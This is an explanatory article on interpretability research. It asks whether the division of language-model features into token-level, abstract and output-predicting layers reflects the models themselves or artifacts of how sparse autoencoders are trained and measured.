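# Is the early, middle and late division of features in language models real or an artifact of sparse autoencoders?

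## What is the early, middle and late division of features, and who proposed it?

A large language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers often report that early layers represent particular words and word pieces, middle layers represent abstract ideas, and late layers represent the choice of what to output next. The best-known statement of this division is in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that studied single neurons. Much of the later evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a layer's activity into thousands or millions of separate units. Researchers choose how to train a sparse autoencoder and how to describe its units, so the pattern could come from the model, the tool, or both.

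### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2, which then goes through the model's layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, ordinary neural network that works on each position separately, and people usually call its hidden units the model's "neurons".

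Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $x_0$ is the token's embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $k$. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token on the list, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

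Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A property found in the vector at layer 20 may have been there since layer 3. "The features of layer 20" can therefore mean what layer 20 adds or everything that has accumulated by then. Studies of MLP neurons look at what a layer adds, while studies of the residual stream look at the accumulated total, which could explain why their results disagree when they do.

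Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, which is called tied embeddings. Other models learn separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and the unembedding need not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues show why using a model with no layers, where each token's vector goes straight to the output. This model can only predict the next token from the current one, so the product of the two matrices has to approximate how often one token follows another. For example, "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama" rather than to "Barack" itself. Every larger transformer also contains this direct path.

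The output matrix can also be used to inspect the middle of the network with little computation. A 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, introduced this method as the "logit lens". It multiplies the vector after any layer by the output matrix, as if it were the final vector, to see which tokens score highest. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the first layers sometimes produced nonsense and sometimes crude guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

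The post's author had expected the early vectors to look like the input and the late ones like the output, with a gradual flip between them. Instead, the original plots, which measured each layer's distance from the output, showed the vectors jumping away from the input after the first layer and then moving smoothly towards the final prediction. In an addendum, the author measured distance from the input, and the early boundary looked less sharp. The first jump was far smaller, and the rare word "plasma" stayed visible well into the network.

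Another limitation is that the lens works only to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. If a network rotated its vectors at every layer, it would lose no information, but the lens could produce gibberish. An early layer that looks like nonsense through the lens may therefore still hold a good deal of information about the coming output.

### Why researchers use sparse autoencoders

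Examining a layer's neurons one at a time often fails to show what the layer represents, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more properties, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap a little. The features seldom interfere as long as few are active at once. There is even less reason to examine single coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that connect to it, without changing the model's behavior.

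If a layer has $m$ dimensions and more than $m$ features, then no method limited to $m$ directions can give each feature its own, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The remedy is a longer list of directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns one. Given a layer's vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, an encoder first computes activations for $M$ units, where $M$ is usually many times $n$:

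$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves no activation negative and, once training has done its work, sets most of them to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few that remain, giving each active unit $i$ its own direction $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

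$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, with weight $\lambda$. The choice of $S$ varies between designs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum of the sizes of the activations (an L1 penalty), while *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of activations above zero (an L0 penalty). A third design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

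McDougall and colleagues call the units "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model itself is supposed to represent. A latent is only an estimate of a feature. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It is normally tiny compared with the size of the dictionary, although some latents, known as dense latents, fire on a large share of tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

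The loss does not measure meaning or how the model later uses the vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that good reconstruction from few latents does not show that the autoencoder has recovered the model's own structure. Researchers can check a learned dictionary against the true one when they use synthetic data, but they have no true dictionary to check against for a language model.

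A latent's type can also depend on whether it is classified by the text that activates it or by its effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of "s", which often follows an apostrophe, weakened most. This latent is token-level by the first criterion but output-predicting by the second. Anyone who sorts latents into types has to choose one criterion or decide how to combine them.

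Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five such suites, including its own, all with SAEs at every layer. A curve of feature types against depth therefore compares dozens of SAEs, and nothing in their training matches a latent at layer 10 with one at layer 11.

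The size of the vectors can also vary by several orders of magnitude across layers and sites, so McDougall and colleagues rescale them before training. Some dictionaries are trained on more than one layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one SAE on the vectors from all layers, partly because matching latents between separate dictionaries is hard. Gemma Scope 2 includes some "crosscoders", which learn one set of latents for four layers jointly.

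### Where the division came from

The idea that deeper layers hold more abstract information is older than the use of SAEs on language models. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) picked ten MLP neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer model and found the 25 passages that most activated each neuron. Graduate students looked for patterns in the passages and labeled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16.

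Geva and colleagues also read each neuron's output vector through the output matrix, much as the logit lens does, and checked whether its top token matched the next token in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 10, then rose to 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Their findings divide the layers into two groups rather than three, because the semantic patterns and the predictive neurons appeared in the same upper layers, with no separate band for output at the end.

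The three-part version appeared in June 2022. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors at Anthropic wanted neurons that people could read, so they changed the function that computes them. Their softmax linear unit,

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

makes large values in a vector suppress small ones: (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). This encourages the network to put a feature on one neuron instead of spreading it over many. In a blinded test, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron and recorded whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The share that passed rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in the new ones, for models of up to 40 layers. At 64 layers the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%.

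Once they had interpretable neurons, the authors looked through models of 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers and noticed that neurons at different depths tended to play different roles. Early neurons often assembled tokens into meaningful units. They called this "de-tokenization". One neuron fired on the "ing" of "Trend|ing", where the bar marks the boundary between two tokens. Three others each fired on the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and none of them fired on it in English.

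Middle neurons represented more abstract concepts. One fired on numbers, whether digits or words, but only when they were counts of people. Late neurons did the reverse of the early ones, turning a word back into the tokens needed to write it. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", as part of writing "st|rag|glers". Another fired on "n" and raised the score of "app", as part of writing "n|app|ies".

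The usual summary of these examples, "token-like features early", is too simple for a neuron that has to detect that the surrounding text is German. The late "st" neuron fires on one given token, so a measure based only on triggering text could well class it as more token-like than the "die" neurons. Elhage and colleagues noticed this mirror-image quality and described a "duality" between early and late layers. Distinguishing the two therefore depends heavily on looking at outputs as well as inputs.

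This is thin evidence for a general layout. The authors called the pattern "very preliminary" and wrote that their exploration did not attempt to be rigorous or systematic. They did not report how many neurons of each type they found at each depth, and they drew no boundaries between the zones. The blinded test measured whether neurons were readable, so it provides no evidence about the depth at which each type occurs.

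The neurons were also a selected group. The team had made almost no progress on early MLP neurons in ordinary models despite a lot of effort, so the early part of the division depends on results from an altered architecture. There were also signs that the alteration made some features readable by pushing others into small activations, where nobody would look. After publication, the team added a warning that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show less about its overall behaviour than it had hoped.

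The division spread anyway and began to influence experiments. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) repeated it and, borrowing from neuroscience, compared early neurons to sensory neurons and late ones to motor neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They found many, but they studied only one layer, so their results cannot show that the middle has more abstract features than other layers.

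By 2026 the idea also had a looser form. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a "conventional view" in which early layers encode words and syntax and deeper layers encode reasoning and context, with no return to tokens at the end. For each token, its method picks the layer that matters most for the next prediction, and these picks matched the conventional view only weakly. The paper reasonably does not treat this as a refutation, since what a layer holds on average and what a single prediction uses are different questions. Researchers also disagree on the number of parts, with two-part and three-part versions and a later hypothesis with four stages.

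### Three separate claims

Someone who says that features divide into early, middle and late may be making any of three claims:

1. Feature types change with depth: the mix of types that researchers measure at one layer differs from the mix at another.
2. They change in distinct stages: the mix stays fairly steady over a run of layers, then shifts quickly to a new one.
3. The pattern belongs to the model: it does not arise from how researchers train the SAEs or describe their latents.

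Features can change with depth without forming stages. For example, in a hypothetical 24-layer model, 72% of the latents at the first layer might respond to a single token, with the share falling by exactly three points per layer to 3% at the last. This model has no boundaries between stages, but averaging its layers in three groups of eight gives 61.5%, 37.5% and 13.5%, which would look like three stages on a bar chart.

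In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned one sparse dictionary for all layers of BERT, a 12-layer model from Google, and tracked how strongly each unit was active at each layer. Activity changed fairly smoothly across layers. For example, a unit for strings of consecutive adjectives began to form at layer 4 and became reliable by layer 8. Yun, Chen and colleagues still sorted the units into low, middle and high levels, which is a convenient way to describe a gradual change but isn't evidence of distinct stages.

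A measured change with depth can also come from the method. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) trained one SAE for each layer of an eight-layer model, with 50 active latents in each. It made the SAEs wider with depth, on the assumption that deeper layers hold denser and more abstract features: 2,688 latents at layers 1 and 2, 3,584 at layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 at layers 6 to 8. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into finer ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer model. So even if this model represented the same kinds of feature at every layer, the deepest SAEs could produce a different mix of types from the shallowest because they have two thirds more latents. Any such differences would fall into three blocks, since the width changes at layers 3 and 6.

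With that design, a difference between layers could come from the model, the width, or both, and nobody can tell how much each contributes. Qwen-Scope avoids this problem by providing SAEs with the same width and L0 at every layer of a given model. But a fixed L0 could also affect the comparison, because 50 active latents may be plenty for the vectors at one layer and too few for those at another.

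## How is a feature's type measured, and what do sparse dictionaries show at each depth?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how abstract a latent is. They use proxies that are easier to compute, such as the number of different tokens a latent fires on or the label a language model gives it. Two proxies can put the same latent in different classes, so a depth profile, which plots one proxy from the first layer to the last, depends partly on which proxy the researchers chose.

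### Counting tokens

The simplest measure is the number of token types a latent fires on. A latent that fires only on "told" has one type, however often the word appears. But this count treats a single stray firing on another word the same as a thousand strong ones. Token entropy corrects for this by weighting each token by its share of the latent's activation. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, then the entropy in bits is

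$$H = \sum_t p_t \log_2 \frac{1}{p_t}$$

A latent that fires on one token has $p_t = 1$ for that token, so its entropy is 0 bits. If its activation is spread equally over eight tokens, the entropy is $8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If 90% of the activation falls on one token and the other 10% is spread equally over ten more, the main token contributes $0.9 \times \log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.14$ bits and the other ten contribute $10 \times 0.01 \times \log_2 100 \approx 0.66$ bits, for a total of about 0.80 bits. This last latent looks fairly broad if we count the eleven tokens it fires on, but its entropy is about a quarter of the eight-token latent's and close to that of a single-word detector.

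In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured the token entropy of SAE latents for Pythia, a family of open language models. They computed it over the examples that activate each latent most strongly, so weak activations hardly count. They warned that token entropy is "not a direct measure of 'abstractness'".

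This entropy measure can be wrong in both directions. A latent that fires on whatever word follows a comma would have very high entropy, even though it depends only on the comma. The German "die" neuron that Elhage and colleagues found would have an entropy of zero, although it depends on context. Tokenizers also usually treat "told", "Told" and "told" with a space before it as separate tokens, so a latent that fired equally on four variants of one word would have an entropy of 2 bits.

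### Testing what a latent needs in order to fire

Researchers can change the text, rather than collect examples, and see whether the latent still fires. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, gave the model each token in its vocabulary separately, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. If a latent fires on one of these prompts, it doesn't need any context to fire.

They also measured how much context a latent needs to fire. They took the text that activates it most and fed the model longer and longer endings of that text, starting with the last token alone, until the latent fired. By this measure, a latent that needs six tokens is more complex than one that needs a single token. The result depends on what counts as firing, so they reported both the first positive activation and the point where activation reached 90% of its maximum.

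The lone-token test tends to overcount token-level latents. A latent for medicine in general might well fire on "nurse", "surgeon" and "ward" when each is shown alone, and it would count the same as a latent that fires only on "nurse". How well tokens predict a latent can also depend on the autoencoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), explanations based on token patterns became worse as L0 rose.

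The reverse mistake, calling a latent abstract when a few words are enough to activate it, appears to be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the top 100 candidate "reasoning" latents in each of several combinations of model, layer and dataset. The researchers inserted each latent's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became significantly more active. Some of these responded only weakly, so they may still need context to fire at full strength. But a latent that fires throughout a worked solution may just be responding to words common in worked solutions.

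A more recent measure looks at how much of the preceding text a latent uses. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, start from a latent's activation $z$ at some position. For each position $t$ up to and including that one, they calculate how strongly $z$ would respond to a small change in the token's embedding $x_t$, and then turn the responses into shares:

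$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{t'} J_{t'}}$$

A latent's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares. The formula is the same as for token entropy, but it measures spread over positions in the text instead of words in the vocabulary. A latent that depends only on the current token scores 0, and the maximum for a window of 128 tokens is 7 bits. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the scale, one for relative clauses scored 3.2 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits.

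Lin and colleagues checked the measure against the token-insertion test by pairing latents that needed context with latents that a few tokens could activate. The latent that needed context had the higher nonlocality in 73–84% of pairs. Nonlocality correlated more weakly (0.27) with a second test, which measures whether a latent survives paraphrasing better than word shuffling. A latent could also read far back in the text without representing anything abstract, for example if it detects whether the current word has appeared before. A score of zero is ambiguous too. Among 25 latents that another method had selected for resisting jailbreaks, 21 scored zero because they fired almost exclusively at the first position of the prompt, whatever the request was about.

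### Asking a language model for a label

Researchers can also show a language model some of a latent's strongest examples and ask for its type. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses ten examples per latent. The model labels a latent a surface pattern if one rule about form, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, explains at least eight of them. It labels the latent a concept if one coherent idea is the best explanation of at least six and no surface rule is enough. Because the threshold for concepts is lower, a latent could be labeled a concept when one word explains seven examples and a looser idea covers the same seven. The prompt also counts named entities as surface patterns, although other researchers might reasonably call a latent for a famous person a concept.

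Human checks suggest that such labels are usable but noisy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 labeled latents as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other. Two graduate students reviewed 500 latents per layer and disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of them. They reclassified 11% of the latents that GPT-4 had labeled semantic.

These categories also mix input and output criteria. The first three describe the text that activates a latent, but a latent counts as "prediction" if its activity correlates with how uncertain the model is about the next token.

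### Profiles from medical records and a board game

The largest reported change with depth comes from a model that does not process ordinary text. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a small transformer trained on medical records, where each token is an event such as a high troponin result or a drug. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents, 16 of them active at a time, at ten points from the input to the output. For one set of outpatient records, they compared the latents at the input (layer 0) with those at layer 6:

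| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean token types per latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The layer-0 figures are less informative than they look, because layer 0 comes before any attention and its latents can only describe the current event. There are also about 14 latents for each of the 220 tokens in the vocabulary. Any model with these dimensions would probably have token detectors at layer 0.

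The layer-6 figures are more informative, but the count of 29.9 types weights every type equally, however much activation each accounts for. 61.9% of latents still had more than 80% of their activation in a single category, such as laboratory results or medications. One latent combined high troponin (30% of its activation) with a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement, which is a plausible clinical pattern. Another had 84% of its activation on warfarin. Token entropy would separate these two latents better than a count of types does.

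Sainsbury and colleagues reported these measures at only two of the ten points, so the measures don't show whether the change was gradual or whether it reversed near the output. They reported reconstruction quality at every point and described it as U-shaped, worst at layer 6 and partly recovering afterwards. But in the outpatient records, the variance explained recovered only from 84.8% to 86.0%, and in the intensive-care records it kept falling to the end, from 89.5% to 88.4%. The individual latents were also unstable. When the researchers retrained the SAE from other random starting points, only 21% of the latents at layer 6 reappeared, compared with 42% at layer 0.

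The board game Othello allows a different kind of check, because the concepts are facts about the board that a program can compute. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves. They trained SAEs on each layer and looked for latents that predict the state of particular squares. Across ten SAE seeds, the best latents at layer 1 mostly concerned the corners and edges. At layers 2 to 4, the central squares, where discs flip often, also became prominent. Du and colleagues interpret this as a move from static to dynamic properties of the board.

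They also looked for latents that predict whether a disc is stable (no later move can flip it). The latents they list for one seed had about 8 strong matches with squares at layer 1, about 45 at each of layers 2 to 4, and fewer than 20 at every later layer. In a second seed the peak was less sharp, and layer 1 already had about 19 matches.

A peak in the middle layers fits the idea that those layers hold abstract features, but the evidence that the latents represent stability is weak. The 20 best matches that Du and colleagues list for layer 2 all involve corner or edge squares. A disc in a corner is always stable, so a latent that only detects whether the corner is occupied would predict its stability perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that their "stability" latents may combine simpler facts about edges and corners. If so, part of the dynamic stage consists of static properties like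 those in layer 1.

### One layer of GPT-2, two opposite answers

The measures conflict most in the middle layers. Dooms and Wilhelm ran their lone-token test on the public RES-JB SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, where they expected complex behavior. They found that 76% of the latents could each be activated by a single token. They also labeled the first 21 latents by hand and found that 13 responded to single tokens or small groups of them, such as "told" or "weeks/months/years".

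Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined the same SAE family with a much stricter definition. They looked at the 20 strongest activations of each latent and applied three rules:

- One word and its variants fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The strongest activation $v_1$ exceeds the second, $v_2$, by a clear margin: $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1 \geq 0.3$.
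- The token is a complete word with a space before it.

They found 331 such latents at layer 0, 17 at layer 1 and one at layer 8. Each layer has 24,576 latents, so about 18,700 latents at layer 8 pass the lone-token test, compared with the one that meets the strict definition.

Both numbers are poor estimates of how many latents at layer 8 are about single words. The lone-token test includes latents that respond to many related words. The strict rules exclude some obvious word detectors, because a latent whose two strongest firings are equally strong fails the second rule even if both are on the same word. Without the third rule, the total over all 12 layers rises from 364 to 4,227. The hand labels suggest that word-like latents are common at layer 8, though 21 is a small sample.

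The two studies agree more on how latents change with depth. Cho and colleagues found fewer single-word latents after layer 0. Dooms and Wilhelm found that, in SAEs they trained themselves, latents at layer 5 started firing after shorter pieces of text than latents at layer 10. So GPT-2's features may become less tied to single tokens with depth, even though "abstract" is a bad description of most layer 8 latents.

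Dooms and Wilhelm suspected that the SAE was partly to blame. Some short token sequences are over a million times more common in training text than others, and an SAE can reduce its error a lot by devoting latents to the common ones. To test this, they gave the SAE a lookup table with one learned vector for each token:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + w_{\text{token}}$$

The table handles the current token, so the latents only have to reconstruct what the context adds. In these "tokenized" SAEs, fewer than 5% of latents fired on any single token shown alone. That figure seems to count only strong activations, so it may not be comparable with the 76%. Blind raters scored the complexity of 20 latents from each SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). With the table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for SAEs with a standard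 sparsity penalty. RES-JB scored 2.5.

The same layer can therefore look mostly token-level or mostly contextual, depending on the dictionary. The token-level latents still reflect real information, because the residual stream keeps a trace of the current token at every depth. Even in the last layer of the models Dooms and Wilhelm tested, the vector for a full prompt was closer to the vector for its final token alone than to that of any other token in the vocabulary more than 20% of the time. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct that trace, so it needs latents for it.

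### Do token-like features return near the output?

Two of the broadest depth profiles rise but don't fall in late layers. They might fall if late layers turn concepts back into tokens, as Elhage and colleagues proposed. Heap and colleagues found that token entropy increased across the layers of trained Pythia models, but not in versions with random weights. Lin and colleagues found that nonlocality rose through the first half of the network and then stayed level. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, average nonlocality leveled off around layers 13 to 16. The shape was similar in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and on encyclopedia text, math problems and Python code.

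The nonlocality of the latents broadly followed that of the whole residual-stream vector. The curve may therefore show how far attention has mixed information between positions by a given layer, and be only weak evidence of which types of latent are present.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did find that some early features become active again near the end. They trained SAEs on individual layers of Pythia-12B and ran each one on vectors from the other layers. Latents from layers 0 and 2 were very active early on, faded in the middle and partly returned towards the end, most clearly at the final layer. Latents from layers 10 and 15 were active mostly near their own depth. When they sorted latents by academic subject, most subjects showed the same gap, with strong activity in the first three blocks, very little in the middle and a return in the last block. They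 suggest that the first and last layers both hold details of particular tokens, which would fit the "duality" that Elhage and colleagues described.

Their SAEs were unusual. Each had only 512 latents for a vector of 5,120 numbers and allowed only one latent to be active at a time. The data consisted of the vectors at the last token of about 26,000 exam questions. There is also no reason to expect an SAE trained on layer 2 to work at layer 15 if the model has changed its coordinates in between, a problem the logit lens shares. Because each question activated a single latent, a shift that sent most questions to the same few latents would make the rest appear inactive, even if the model had kept all the information. The return at the end shows that the last layer resembles the first in some respects, but it doesn't show that early features were absent from the middle.

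*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) offers some support for a change late in the network. Latents shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while latents specific to one language were more common in the middle to late layers. One would expect this if the model works partly in a form shared across languages and then has to choose words in a particular language. But latents shared by two to eight languages followed the same pattern as the language-specific ones, so shared and specific latents do not separate cleanly by depth.

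### Where the profiles agree and conflict

The profiles agree best about the early layers. Latents there are more closely tied to the current token than later latents are, whether measured by entropy, number of token types or amount of context. This has to be true at layer 0, because attention has not yet brought in information from other tokens. Entropy and nonlocality keep rising well beyond layer 0 in several models. This rise is more informative, and it supports the claim that feature types change with depth, at least over the first half of the network.

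Results for the middle layers conflict mostly because studies use different definitions and dictionaries. A share of 76% and a count of one cannot both describe how token-like GPT-2's layer 8 is, and moving the current token into a lookup table changes the result again. Cho and colleagues found large differences in single-token counts between SAE families. A percentage of "abstract" latents at one depth therefore means little without the definition and the SAE used to produce it.

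These measures are less conclusive for the late layers, because nearly all of them depend only on what activates a latent. A late latent that fires in many different contexts where the next word is likely to be "the" would have high token entropy, and possibly high nonlocality, even though it predicts only one word. A flat or rising curve near the output is therefore compatible with an output-predicting stage. Finding such a stage requires a measure of what latents write, such as the comparison of decoder vectors with the output matrix in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026).

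These results also give little support for distinct stages. The clinical study reported feature types at only two depths, and the nonlocality curve has at most one bend. Sawmya and colleagues divided Pythia-12B into three blocks by how similar the layers' vectors are, but the middle block covers layers 4–35, almost the whole network, and the other two cover layers 1–3 and layer 36.

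## Does the pattern appear when no sparse autoencoder is used?

Researchers can look for the division without training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by removing layers, reading the residual stream directly, or sorting the model's neurons by what they write to it. If the division still appears, SAE training can't be its only cause.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a broad set of such tests and proposed that language models work in four stages. Their June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. Most tests used a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text.

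### Deleting and swapping layers

A layer only adds to the residual stream, so researchers can skip it and pass the stream on unchanged. They can also swap two neighboring layers, so that a five-layer model runs in the order 1-2-4-3-5. Lad and colleagues did both at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They measured how often the model's top prediction stayed the same and how much its probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

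The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range apparently excludes the worst cases, because deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Models damaged this way spread their probability over many tokens instead of repeating one. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

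Deleting a layer measures how much the rest of the network depends on it, not what it represents. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding and puts token vectors into the form that later layers need. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike its training input, which would harm the model's predictions whatever kind of feature the first layer held.

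The robustness of the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because neighboring layers might do overlapping work or later layers might repair the damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open-source models. If layer 11 normally cancels half of what layer 10 writes, then deleting layer 10 also removes the cancellation, and the net loss is only half of what layer 10 wrote.

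Removing early layers can also harm models that don't process text. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data and found that removing early layers drastically reduced performance in most of them. This kind of drop is therefore poor evidence that early layers contain token-like features.

### Comparing the layers' representations

Lad and colleagues also compared the vectors at different layers, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of texts, one computes how similar each pair of texts is at one layer, which gives a table $K$, and does the same at another layer, which gives a table $L$. CKA measures how well the tables agree:

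$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\;\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

HSIC essentially centers the two tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. A CKA score of 1 means both layers arrange the texts the same way. Rotating one layer's vectors doesn't change the score, so CKA avoids the main weakness of the logit lens.

The maps for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B contained blocks of neighboring layers with similar representations, and other models showed similar trends. The tabular models also had blocks of similar layers. CKA does not show what the layers in a block represent or whether the blocks are real steps.

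### The four proposed stages

These results led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages, each with signatures that researchers should be able to observe:

| Stage | Proposed function | Claimed signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; attention does much of the work |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes become more accurate, and copying activity between runs has more effect, but the next-token prediction hardly improves |
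| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the output distribution starts to narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that only add noise | Suppression neurons appear, the distribution narrows further and MLP outputs grow |

The version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration". This proposal splits the output end of the three-part division in two. It also describes what layers do, while the three-part division describes the kinds of features they hold, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

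### Early layers: attention to nearby tokens

If early layers join tokens into words, their attention should favor nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured the share of each token's attention that went to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Early layers strongly favored nearby tokens, and this bias weakened with depth.

They also found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that seems to assemble words. When a word such as "circumnavigate" is split into several tokens, its last token attends most strongly to its first. The head doesn't do this when the last tokens of a sequence don't form a word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recovered some aspects of the same process from a model's weights, without running the model on any text. This evidence is similar to Elhage and colleagues' finding of neurons for split words, and it does concern what early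 layers compute.

The attention curve is weaker evidence. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes early attention as diffuse and late attention as local, which is nearly the opposite of what Lad and colleagues found. Attention sinks may explain part of the conflict. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention without contributing much. A middle-layer head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token has at most 10% left for nearby tokens, so it looks less local by Lad and colleagues' measure even though it gathers hardly any distant context. However, sinks don't explain why the two studies disagree about the last layers.

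### Middle layers: probes for word sense

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's vectors to test whether the vectors contain particular information. Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In every model family they tested, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

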